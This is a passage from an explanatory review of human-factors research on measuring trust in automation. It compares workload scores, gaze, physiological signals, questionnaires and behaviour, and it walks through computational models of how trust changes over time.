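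| Prompted rating | At the next prompt, often a minute or more later | The interruption; busy people may answer late or carelessly |
| Second task | Within seconds, though a stable estimate needs many responses | How much the person cares about the second task |
| Pupil size | Within about a second | Changes in light |
| Heart rate | Within several seconds | Movement, fear, excitement |
| Heart rate variability | After a minute or more, because it needs many heartbeats | Breathing, fitness, stress |

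### How load and trust can affect each other

High workload can make people use automation they don't trust. A driver who doubts her lane-keeping system may still leave it on because her children are fighting in the back seat and she has no attention to spare for steering. Kohn and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake such reliance for high trust. They also cite evidence that people with too little to do may check automation routinely. Researchers could therefore mistake checking out of boredom for distrust.

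Distrust can also raise workload, because checking takes effort. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust in automation had an average NASA-TLX score of 4.88, compared with 4.24 for drivers with high trust. Mental demand and effort accounted for about nine-tenths of the gap (calculated from the published averages), while physical and temporal demand hardly differed. We would expect this pattern if the low-trust drivers were watching the car more carefully. But the researchers compared existing groups of drivers, so some people may have trusted the car less because they found the drive demanding, or an anxious temperament may have affected both trust and workload ratings.

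Automation may reduce workload, or it may replace the work of doing a task with the work of monitoring it. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a swarm either by remote control or through an interface that handled much of the detailed steering. The interface reduced their average workload from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. The reduction was moderate, perhaps because people still had to watch the shape of the swarm and decide when to change commands.

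A busy person also sees less of what the automation does. If she notices its mistakes but misses many of its successes, high workload could lower her trust even though the automation works as well as before. If she misses the mistakes instead, her trust could stay too high.

### Experiments that changed the workload

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, tested how workload affects trust in automation with 34 students in a simple flight simulator. The students kept a drifting target in a square, managed fuel and watched four gauges. An alarm helped with the gauges, and 70 per cent of its warnings were correct. The students completed two 20-minute blocks. In one, the force pushing the target changed direction twice as often, so the target needed more attention.

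The harder target raised workload from 66 to 77. Sato and colleagues added the six ratings together, so these totals equal averages of 11.0 and 12.8 on a 21-point scale. Trust in the alarm's performance fell from 44.2 to 41.6 on a scale from 5 to 60, although the alarm was just as accurate. Scores on the Jian checklist did not clearly change.

Students also looked at the gauges less when the target was harder, 11 per cent of the time instead of 13. Sato and colleagues suggest that they therefore saw less of the alarm's behaviour and misjudged how good it was. Another part of the experiment makes this explanation less convincing, because looking less was evidently not enough to lower trust. Half the students were told to track the target better than they had in practice, and the other half were allowed to track it worse. When the target was harder, workload rose in both groups, with no clear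 difference between them. Trust fell from 45.5 to 40.4 in the group allowed to track worse, but stayed at 42.8 in the group told to track better. The group told to track better looked at the gauges less overall (10 per cent of the time, compared with 14), yet its average trust was almost the same as the other group's.

The order of cause and effect is uncertain too. *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace* (2018) reports two similar experiments in which a more demanding tracking task lowered trust in an alarm. An analysis of the first suggested that the lower trust in turn changed where people looked, but the second did not replicate this result.

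The stakes may even reverse the effect of workload on trust. When researchers warned students that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, a harder tracking task tended to raise trust in the same kind of alarm. The type of workload may matter too. *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking* (Sato, Jackson and Yamani, 2024) found that the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. There is no general rule for inferring a change in trust from a rise in workload.

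### Experiments that changed the automation

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, 30 people played a game in which they defended cities from missiles. An automated agent aimed at the missiles, and players could take over whenever they wanted. The agents differed in how often they hit their targets and whether their errors followed a predictable pattern. The table shows players' average scores and how long they aimed manually in each 90-second round.

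| Agent | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Trust (1 to 11) | Seconds of manual aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aim | 4.79 | 10.61 | 1.0 |
| Reliable, predictable errors | 9.64 | 7.82 | 5.3 |
| Reliable, unpredictable errors | 11.57 | 6.28 | 10.6 |
| Unreliable, predictable errors | 14.62 | 2.16 | 24.2 |
| Unreliable, unpredictable errors | 15.47 | 2.17 | 27.7 |

Workload and trust had a correlation of −0.73, so workload alone could have predicted trust fairly well. This is probably because bad agents both gave players reason to distrust them and left players with more work. Players spent about as long aiming with the unreliable agents as they did with no agent (25 seconds).

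The correlation therefore depends on what the researchers varied. The game also had three levels of difficulty, with missiles arriving four times as often at the hardest level as at the easiest. Difficulty had a correlation of only −0.08 with trust, though players always went from easy to hard, so growing familiarity with each agent may have hidden some of its effect. The last two rows of the table show that players found the unpredictable agent slightly but significantly more demanding than the predictable one, yet their trust in the two was equally low.

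*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* separates trust from workload more clearly. In this experiment with 193 people, average trust was 3.14 for more reliable automation and 2.30 for less reliable automation, but workload did not differ significantly. Making the automation more transparent, by displaying more about its advice, lowered workload from 57.6 to 53.0 and left trust about the same.

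Vogl and colleagues found a similar separation, except that transparency made workload worse. Their automation could take over part of the aviators' work when a model estimated that they had too much to do. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons raised workload, probably because they gave busy aviators more to read, but did not significantly change trust. Letting aviators choose whether to hand over a task, instead of forcing the handover, increased trust. (A pilot study from the same laboratory, by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, also examined reliance under heavy demand.)

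The trust result needs some caution because Vogl and colleagues combined a questionnaire with measures of reliance and gaze, and a forced handover changes how much people use the automation whether or not they trust it. The effect of transparency on workload also depended on the type of handover, so transparency and handover type didn't affect trust and workload entirely separately.

### Why a workload score isn't a trust score

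A workload score describes the conditions in which someone decides whether to use automation, but it doesn't show how much they trust it. Two drivers may both score 70 on NASA-TLX at the same junction, one because she is checking a car she distrusts and the other because she is trying to read a map while a car she trusts steers. The score shows that both had little attention to spare, which helps explain what they did next.

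Workload can also hide the effect of automation reliability on behaviour. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were correct 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high, but the displays' reliability made little difference to how many they detected. A researcher who treated missed failures as a sign of trust would have concluded that people trusted the automation more when they were busy, but they may just have had less time to look for failures.

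Researchers can separate workload from trust by testing each level of workload with each level of automation reliability. The table gives invented results for reliance.

| | Reliable automation | Unreliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| High workload | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Here, more reliable automation raises reliance by 0.40 under low workload and by 0.25 under high workload. Higher workload raises reliance by 0.15 for reliable automation and by 0.30 for unreliable automation. If trust ratings changed with the automation's reliability but not with workload, the extra reliance under high workload would be due to something other than trust. A researcher who tested only reliable automation under low workload and unreliable automation under high workload would find reliance of 0.70 and 0.60, and could easily conclude that people hardly cared how reliable the automation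 was.

Changes in workload and changes in the automation's reliability have to be independent in practice. The extra workload should come from a task that the automation has no part in, such as the tracking task in the experiment by Sato and colleagues. Automation failures should create as little extra work as possible, or unreliable automation will raise workload, as it did in the missile game. Researchers also need to check which successes and failures participants saw, since a busy participant may have had a different experience of the same automation.

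Measuring workload and correcting for it statistically is a weaker alternative. Like distraction, workload can partly result from how much someone trusts the automation, so the correction may remove part of the effect of trust. Some models therefore estimate trust, workload and risk together instead of correcting for workload.

### Gaze and skin conductance

Some researchers hope to measure trust itself from second to second using signals from the body. Gaze is the most established candidate. A person who looks often at what the automation is doing presumably trusts it less. In an experiment on automated parking by de Visser and colleagues, people spent more time watching a system they said they trusted less.

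Less looking suggests more trust only if people are free to look. In the flight simulator, a harder tracking task reduced both trust in the alarm and time spent looking at the gauges. The 96 people who supervised three displays looked at all of them about equally, even though one made six times as many mistakes as another. They may have trusted the displays as a single system, or looked at them evenly out of habit.

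In *Eye, Heart, the Brain*, drivers who took over from an automated car reported lower trust and looked more at the automation button or dashboard, while those who didn't take over looked more at the rear-view mirror. Drivers may have looked at the button because they distrusted the automation or because they were preparing to press it.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, recorded gaze and brain activity from 13 people in a driving simulator. The car drove normally, then aggressively and hesitantly in either order. Only aggressive driving significantly lowered trust. But the total time people spent in long fixations, looking at one place for more than 0.4 seconds, rose more during hesitant driving (from 134 to 229 seconds) than during aggressive driving (to 166 seconds). The hesitant car stopped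 for longer on the same route, which probably gave people more time to make long fixations.

Skin conductance rises when a person sweats, usually within a few seconds of an event. A driver might sweat because she distrusts the car, but Kohn and colleagues note that positive emotion, anxiety and high workload can also make her sweat. They advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as the main measure of trust, and doubt that either will ever be more than moderately related to it.

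Combining signals can improve predictions without solving this problem. In one simulator experiment, researchers trained a model on drivers' skin conductance, heart rate and gaze. It predicted their trust with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 89.1 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for a simpler model. If drivers in that experiment were stressed whenever their trust was low, such a model could do well by detecting stress. It might then make the wrong prediction for a driver who trusts her car but is stressed about being late for a flight.

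### Brain responses to an automated system's mistakes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp many times a second. This is fast enough to follow situational trust, but the signals are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that activity at the front of the head fell during both aggressive and hesitant driving, although trust fell only during aggressive driving. They note that other researchers associate this region with workload and the control of attention.

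Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, looked for a more specific signal. They adapted the flanker task, in which people normally identify the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side. The 24 participants, all employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, mostly watched a simulated machine-learning model do the task. They saw an S or an H, followed by the model's answer, 160 times in each of four blocks. The model was right 90 per cent of the time in two blocks and 60 per cent in the other two. After each block, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

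The researchers compared the brain's average response to the model's mistakes with its average response to correct answers. A positive response about 0.2 seconds after the answer was larger for mistakes, by about the same amount at both levels of reliability. Another positive response, between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, depended on reliability. It was clearly larger for mistakes when the model was usually right, but not significantly larger when the model was often wrong.

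Stites and colleagues interpret the later response as a sign of surprise rather than trust, although participants also trusted the 90 per cent model more. Rare events are known to produce a similar response, and mistakes were a quarter as common in the 90 per cent blocks.

The correlations with trust ratings support this caution, since the later response was significantly related to trust in only one of the four blocks, with a correlation of −0.49. People with larger responses in that block trusted the model less, whereas the comparison between models had linked larger responses to greater trust. A large response alone therefore can't show whether someone's trust is high or low.

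Even that one correlation may be due to chance. Stites and colleagues tested 12 correlations between brain responses and trust, but the published p-value of 0.032 appears to be corrected for only two. Correcting for all 12 would raise it to about 0.19 (calculated from the published test statistic).

The task also involved little trust by most definitions, because participants lost nothing when the model was wrong and never had to decide whether to use its answer. Stites and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They chose a simple task so that they could precisely time the brain's response to each mistake, which is much harder when someone is driving.

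The experiment also did not produce a trust score for each moment. The response to a single mistake is too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged the responses over a block. With the 90 per cent model, that meant at most 16 mistakes over about nine minutes. The recording could time the start of a response to within a few milliseconds, but it could not show whether a person's trust had changed since the previous mistake.

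Stites and colleagues suggest studying cases in which a model gives an unexpected answer that turns out to be right. If the later response were just as large in these cases, it would be a sign of surprise, and a sudden gain in trust could look the same as a sudden loss.

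## Do surveys, behaviour and momentary measures agree?

If questionnaires, logs of use and momentary measures all reflected trust well, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the others. Average trust and average use often change in the same direction when the automation improves or the road becomes more dangerous. But people who say they trust automation more use it only slightly more than others, and small experiments often find no relationship.

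### A test with Army aviators

Ranes and colleagues took measures from all three timescales in one experiment. Seventeen US Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flight hours each, did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, which counted as delegation. If their performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested automating it, and accepting the suggestion counted as compliance. Reliance was how long the automation was on.

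The aviators completed the six-item propensity questionnaire by Jessup and colleagues and then did four trials of about five minutes each. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. The aviators rated their workload several times during each trial and filled in the Jian checklist afterwards. The table shows the p-value for each relationship between a questionnaire and another measure.

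| Predictor | Trust ratings | Reliance | Delegation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | 0.047 | above 0.48 | 0.738 | 0.716 |
| Trust ratings | – | above 0.48 | 0.990 | 0.386 |

Aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation gave higher trust ratings. The correlation across aviators was roughly 0.49 (calculated from the published test statistic), but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.78. Neither questionnaire predicted any of the three kinds of use. This is most surprising for delegation, which Kohn and colleagues expect to be a clearer sign of trust than reliance, because reliance can be completely passive.

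The task itself mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management in 87 per cent of trials and tracking in 75 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for communications and 35 per cent for system monitoring. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so handing them over probably saves more effort.

Workload predicted compliance, averaging 20.78 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.85 when they did not. The main analysis gave a p-value below 0.001, but a check suited to outcomes that vary little gave 0.036, so the evidence is weaker than the first figure suggests. Aviators may have complied more when busy simply because they wanted help.

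Greater use of the automation was not associated with lower workload (p = 0.957), although each extra 10 percentage points of reliance was associated with a task score about 1 point higher. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the work felt no easier because aviators kept monitoring the automation. Alternatively, aviators may have turned the automation on when they were busiest. It could then have reduced their workload, but not below the level at quieter times, when they worked by hand.

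Delegating a task also increased reliance more than complying with a prompt did, which the researchers take as a sign that people stay with automation longer when they choose it themselves. But timing may explain some of the difference. Aviators could delegate a task as soon as the trial began, while a prompt appeared only after performance had dipped, when less of the trial was left.

Finally, aviators used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90. Ranes and colleagues think both levels may have seemed good enough. They do not report whether trust ratings differed between the two levels. If the ratings were also the same, the aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability in five minutes. If trust was higher at 90 per cent, the experiment would be much better evidence that trust can change without a change in use.

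### Hand position before a collision alert

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) compared trust questionnaires with the position of drivers' hands, which can be tracked from second to second. The researchers analysed videos of 25 people who each went through eight near-collisions in a simulated automated car. They scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel) at five moments, from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after it. The scoring came from a 2021 study by Yu, Bao and colleagues, in which drivers with less trust held the wheel higher.

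Drivers' hands moved up slightly as the alert approached, and Petkac and colleagues conclude that drivers were gradually losing trust. But time accounted for only about 0.06 per cent of the variance in hand position. The published p-value of 0.03 appears to leave out a correction that the researchers say they applied where necessary. With the correction, it would be about 0.08 (calculated from the published test statistic). Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, because a driver who sees another car coming may get ready to steer even if she fully trusts her own car.

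The car behaved the same way for everyone, but the researchers told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and the other to be ready to take over if the car prompted them. The first group's hands were higher, with an average score of 3.60 compared with 2.45. Petkac and colleagues interpret this as lower trust, but the first group may just have been following instructions.

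The drivers had also completed the Jian checklist and the Chancey scale after the last near-collision. The two groups' averages did not differ significantly on either, which the researchers describe as a dissociation between questionnaires and behaviour. But the second group scored slightly higher on both scales, consistent with the difference in hand positions. On the Chancey scale, the gap was about half a standard deviation (calculated from the published test statistic), too small to detect reliably with 25 people. A significant difference in behaviour and a non-significant one on the questionnaires therefore do not show that the measures disagree.

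The correlations between hand position and the parts of the two scales are more direct evidence. The only significant one was in the second group, where drivers who reported more distrust held their hands lower (a correlation of −0.65), the opposite of what the scoring assumes. This may well be chance, since the group had only 12 or 13 people. If the researchers tested all five parts of the scales in both groups, the chance of at least one p-value as low as theirs (0.02) would be nearly one in five.

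### Correlations across many experiments

Several small experiments together can give a better estimate of how closely trust and use are related than any one alone. The opening chapter of Patton's dissertation collects 25 published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, which means that trust accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in use between people.

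The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.24 to 0.97, so it is hardly evidence of strong agreement. Another correlation from the same paper, also based on six people, was −0.16.

The average relationship across the 25 correlations is weak, and it depends heavily on one experiment. Five of the correlations come from the 2020 experiment by Chien, Lewis and colleagues with 360 people in three countries. These five carry about half of the total weight, apparently because the same people are counted more than once. Without them, the weighted average would fall to about 0.10 (calculated from the published table).

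Patton found a somewhat closer link between trust and monitoring. People who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But that average combines only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from just six people. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, note that some driving studies have found a link between trust and monitoring while others have not.

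The published version of the review, by Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also looks at experiments that changed the automation's reliability. More reliable automation raised both trust ratings and use, but it raised ratings twice as fast. (How much faster depends partly on how one compares a point on a rating scale with a percentage of use.)

This is consistent with the weak correlations across people, because better automation can raise everyone's trust and use while people still differ widely in how much they use it. A designer can therefore use both measures to compare two versions of a system, even if a person's score on one doesn't predict their score on the other.

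Love and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. Wiegmann and colleagues questioned whether reported trust and trusting behaviour reflect the same thing. However, an estimate of reliability is a belief about the aid, not trust itself, and people also weigh the aid's ability against their own when deciding whether to use it.

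### Experiments that found agreement

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, found very strong agreement between trust ratings and decisions made close together. In their first experiment, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed imaginary patients. In each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned which answer was right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, how often they switched to its answer correlated with the trust they had reported just before, with coefficients between 0.80 and 0.95.

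To get these figures, Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by level of trust, calculated the share of switches at each level, and correlated those shares with trust. This averages out most of the noise in individual decisions, so the figures describe groups of decisions rather than single ones. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30 per cent at a trust of 0 to 70 per cent at a trust of 10, and every level is equally common. The shares would correlate perfectly with trust, but the correlation between trust and individual decisions would be only about 0.25.

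The effect can still matter in practice. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. But when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to identify moments of high or low trust from the record of each interaction, none of their methods was accurate enough. This is what we would expect if trust makes a decision more or less likely but does not determine it.

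A strong correlation can also come from two similar questions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI model's moral judgement and its reasoning. On seven-point scales, they rated how much they agreed with the judgement and then whether they would trust the system to make similar ones. The two ratings correlated at 0.82. Trust correlated less strongly, at −0.45, with whether people said the reasoning contained an error. Agreement with a judgement is an opinion, and nobody had to act on it, so the 0.82 correlation is little evidence of whether trust predicts behaviour.

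Ebinger and colleagues found that the group averages of three measures agreed in a driving simulator. Forty people drove an automated car in sunshine and then in heavy rain. Eight times per drive, a voice asked how much they trusted the system at that moment. In the rain, they reported less trust, took over more often and watched the road more. The car also swerved slightly in the rainy drive, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. These conditions could have affected all three measures, and drivers might have watched the road more in the rain even if their trust had stayed the same.

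### Measures of different things at different times

Some disagreements arise because two measures concern different things. The aviators' checklist measured trust in "the system", but the system automated four tasks, and aviators delegated some far more often than others. Each aviator had only one trust score per trial, so the score could not have predicted that he would delegate one task and not another. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman advise naming the task, and a separate rating for each of the four kinds of automation would have had a much better chance of predicting use.

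The propensity questionnaire was even less specific, since its questions were about automated agents in general. Srinivasan and Thomason cite two earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict how much people relied on an AI.

Timing can also make measures disagree. Petkac and colleagues scored hand positions over two seconds, but drivers completed the questionnaires only after all eight near-collisions. The researchers suggest that drivers' memories had faded by then, although they did not test this. Drivers might also have lost trust only briefly at each alert, which would not show up in a rating at the end. In *Humans vs. Robots*, people also rated their trust in a robot after a task, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had used its pointing gestures.

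Trust and behaviour may also recover at different speeds. In a third drive, Ebinger and colleagues made the automated car swerve into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell immediately and took a while to recover, whereas drivers' monitoring rose when the failure began and fell as soon as it ended. A researcher who compared the two measures a minute later might have found low trust and little monitoring, and concluded that they were unrelated, even though both had responded to the same failure.

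Measures taken close together can still disagree. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange. After giving a first answer for each image, participants saw an automated aid's recommendation and could change their answer. Across 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other half. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

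Average trust hardly changed in either group. But when people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant by itself. Holland and colleagues conclude that use can change independently of trust.

This conclusion is probably right, but people may not have noticed any change in the aid. They did not learn which answers were correct, so they had little evidence about its reliability. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70 per cent of the time. If the aid is always right, her first answer is wrong whenever they disagree. If the aid is right half the time and its errors are unrelated to hers, her first answer is right in 70 per cent of their disagreements. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so she would switch more often with the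 better aid even if her opinion of it never changed. Asking people how confident they were in each first answer would help test this explanation.

The relationship between attitudes and use may also change during a session. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* reports an X-ray screening experiment in which participants received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among participants who relied on advice, those who liked the aid more than the person shifted towards the aid during the first half of the task. Later, neither liking nor trust was related to whose advice participants used. A single correlation for the whole session could have missed the early relationship.

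### Differences between people and changes within a person

Trust and use can be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person, as with the driver with a sore shoulder. A study that mixes the two relationships may find no relationship. The table gives invented results for three pilots, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Aviator | Trust, trial 1 | Reliance, trial 1 | Trust, trial 2 | Reliance, trial 2 |
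|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 58% | 55 | 74% |
| B | 55 | 52% | 65 | 68% |
| C | 65 | 46% | 75 | 62% |

Each aviator's trust rises by 10 points between trials, and his reliance by 16 percentage points. But the aviators with higher average trust use the automation less, perhaps because they are also more confident in their own skill. In the pooled data from all six trials, the correlation between trust and reliance is exactly zero.

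To separate the two relationships, the researcher can include in the analysis both each person's average trust and how far each trial's rating is from that average. In this example, a higher average would predict less use, while a rating above the person's own average would predict more.

In their analysis, Ranes and colleagues let each aviator have a different baseline level of use, which reduces this problem. But they report a single result for trust ratings, and that result may combine differences between aviators with changes from trial to trial. The correlations in Patton's review are all between people, so they don't measure changes within one person.

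Srinivasan and Thomason's correlations have the opposite weakness because they combine everyone's decisions. Some of the agreement could come from people who always trusted the AI and often followed it, rather than from people whose decisions changed with their trust.

### Too little variation

Trust can't explain differences in use if everyone uses the automation about equally. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases. Even if trust perfectly determined who delegated, the correlation between a normally distributed trust score and such an uneven yes-or-no outcome could not exceed about 0.63. The X-ray experiment had the reverse problem, because participants largely ignored both advisers.

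Trust may also have varied too little among the aviators, who had similar training and worked for the same organisation. If trust correlated with use at 0.6 in a broad population, and trust varied only half as much among aviators, the correlation among aviators would be about 0.35. Comparing automation with a wider range of reliability might also help. Ranes and colleagues acknowledge that 70 and 90 per cent reliability are fairly close, and that larger differences might have changed behaviour.

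### How much noise could hide

As with reaction times to a single event, noise in either measure makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability means measurement reliability. Suppose trust and use truly correlate at 0.6, the trust questionnaire has a measurement reliability of 0.9, and use in one short trial has a measurement reliability of 0.4. The square root of 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.6, so the researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Trust would seem to account for 13 per cent of the variance in use instead of 36 per cent. (Ranes and colleagues don't report the measurement reliability of their behavioural scores, so 0.4 is only an illustration.)

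A small sample adds further uncertainty. To calculate a 95 per cent interval, researchers first convert the correlation r to a quantity called Fisher's z:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.36, Fisher's z is 0.377. With 17 independent people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 / √(17 − 3), or 0.524, so the interval for z runs from −0.147 to 0.901. This corresponds to correlations from about −0.15 to 0.72. An experiment of this size could therefore easily find no significant relationship even if the true correlation were 0.6. If the true correlation were 0.36, the experiment would detect it only about three times in ten.

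The study measured each aviator in four trials, and averaging the four scores would raise the measurement reliability of use from 0.4 to 0.73 (by the Spearman–Brown formula) and the expected correlation to 0.49. But with 17 people, the chance of detecting that correlation would still be only about one in two. So the aviator study shows that these questionnaires were not much help in predicting what these 17 people did, but it can't show that trust and use are unrelated.

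Noise is a less convincing explanation for the low average in Patton's review, which combines results from many more people. With the measurement reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.25, which is still weak. For the true correlation to be 0.6, the measure of use would need a reliability of about 0.07, so low that a person's score in one session would barely predict her score in the next. More likely, people who trust automation equally really differ in how much they use it, because they also differ in self-confidence, workload and what they have to gain.

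## Can measures from different timescales be combined in one model?

A model can combine measures from different timescales if it specifies how fast each part of trust changes and how researchers can observe it. Several models do this for two timescales, and some predict people's trust ratings fairly well. Predicting when a particular person will turn the automation on or off has proved harder.

### Trust carried over between trials

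One of the earliest models comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Operators ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the resulting equation as

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t. P is the plant's performance (output divided by input), and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the three φ terms set how much the previous trial affects trust, and a(t) is random noise.

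Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, A₁ is 4, A₂ is −2 and the other terms are zero (all invented values). If the plant runs at 80 per cent efficiency without faults, trust settles at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 4 × 0.8 = 8. A fault that leaves output unchanged lowers trust to 6. Over the next three trials, trust recovers to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6. A single fault therefore affects trust for several trials, as it did in Lee and Moray's data.

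Performance here means the performance of the whole plant, including whatever the operator controls by hand. An operator who wasted juice through her own mistakes would therefore seem to trust the automation less. The equation also has no term for lasting differences between people.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, modelled how much operators used automation from their trust, their self-confidence and a personal bias for or against automatic control. The model accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Lee estimated the biases from the same data, so they were bound to improve the fit. But in a further experiment, the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes to automation. This is early evidence that dispositions and session-by-session changes belong in the same model.

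### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler rule, which Chung and Yang later adopted, with two running totals, α for successes and β for failures:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If α starts at 3 and β at 1, trust is 3/4, or 0.75. A success worth 1 raises α to 4 and trust to 4/5, or 0.80. If a failure worth 2 follows, β rises to 3 and trust falls to 4/7, or 0.57. (The 2023 review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues prints the two cases for β the wrong way round, so that a success would increase both totals and a failure neither.)

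Trust becomes more stable as the totals grow. With α at 30 and β at 10, trust is again 0.75, but a failure worth 2 now lowers it only to 0.71. After very many trials, the starting values hardly matter, and trust approaches

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the automation's reliability, s is the value of a success and f the value of a failure. If failures count double, trust in automation that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.82.

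The starting values can represent what a person brings to the system, and the running totals represent what she learns. Nothing in the model represents the present situation. The order of events also has no effect, so a failure an hour ago counts as much as one a minute ago. This is a problem if the automation changes. Suppose an experienced user has α at 90 and β at 20, and a faulty update causes ten failures in a row. Her predicted trust falls only from 0.82 to 0.69, although many people would have stopped trusting the system by then. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant ability.

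They tested it on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that detected threats. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, that person's own ratings from the first ten trials, and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Xu and Dudek's model of interventions, OPTIMo.

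The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' record of successes and failures, with no data on interventions. Guo and Yang also don't report the error from simply repeating a person's latest rating. That baseline would be useful because their own model depended on recent ratings. Its error rose from 0.059 when people rated their trust every two trials to 0.085 when they did so every 25.

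### Adding memory and expectations

In 2017, Akash and colleagues proposed a model in which three things pull on trust at once. One is the latest experience, E. Another is cumulative trust, C, an average of past trust that gives recent levels more weight. The third is expectation bias, B, which stays constant during an interaction but can differ between interactions. After each event,

T(n + 1) = T(n) + αₑ[E(n) − T(n)] + α_c[C(n) − T(n)] + α_b[B − T(n)]

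C(n + 1) = (1 − γ)C(n) + γT(n)

The three α values set the strength of each pull, and γ sets how quickly earlier trust loses weight in cumulative trust. Suppose trust, cumulative trust and expectation bias are all 0.7, αₑ is 0.2, and α_c and α_b are both 0.1. A failure (E = 0) lowers trust by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, to 0.56. At the next event, cumulative trust and expectation bias each raise it by about 0.014, on top of the effect of the new experience. Trust can therefore drop quickly after a failure while the person's longer history still influences it.

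In this model, unlike Guo and Yang's, initial expectations never fade within an interaction. If experience averages 0.9 for a long time, cumulative trust catches up with trust, which then settles at

(αₑ × 0.9 + α_b × B) / (αₑ + α_b)

With the weights above, a person with an expectation bias of 0.9 ends up with a trust level of 0.9, while a person with a bias of 0.3 ends up at 0.7, however many successes she sees. In Guo and Yang's model, two people would end up with equal trust if they both gave the same weight to successes and the same weight to failures. An experiment could test which model is right if it measured expectations beforehand and ran long enough for trust ratings to level off.

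In *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (2019), Hu, Akash and colleagues fitted a model with the same three influences to data from two experiments, one with 581 people and the other with 333. American participants trusted the machine less than Indian participants and reacted more strongly when it missed something. Akash and colleagues had earlier grouped people by nationality and gender in the same way, according to *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020).

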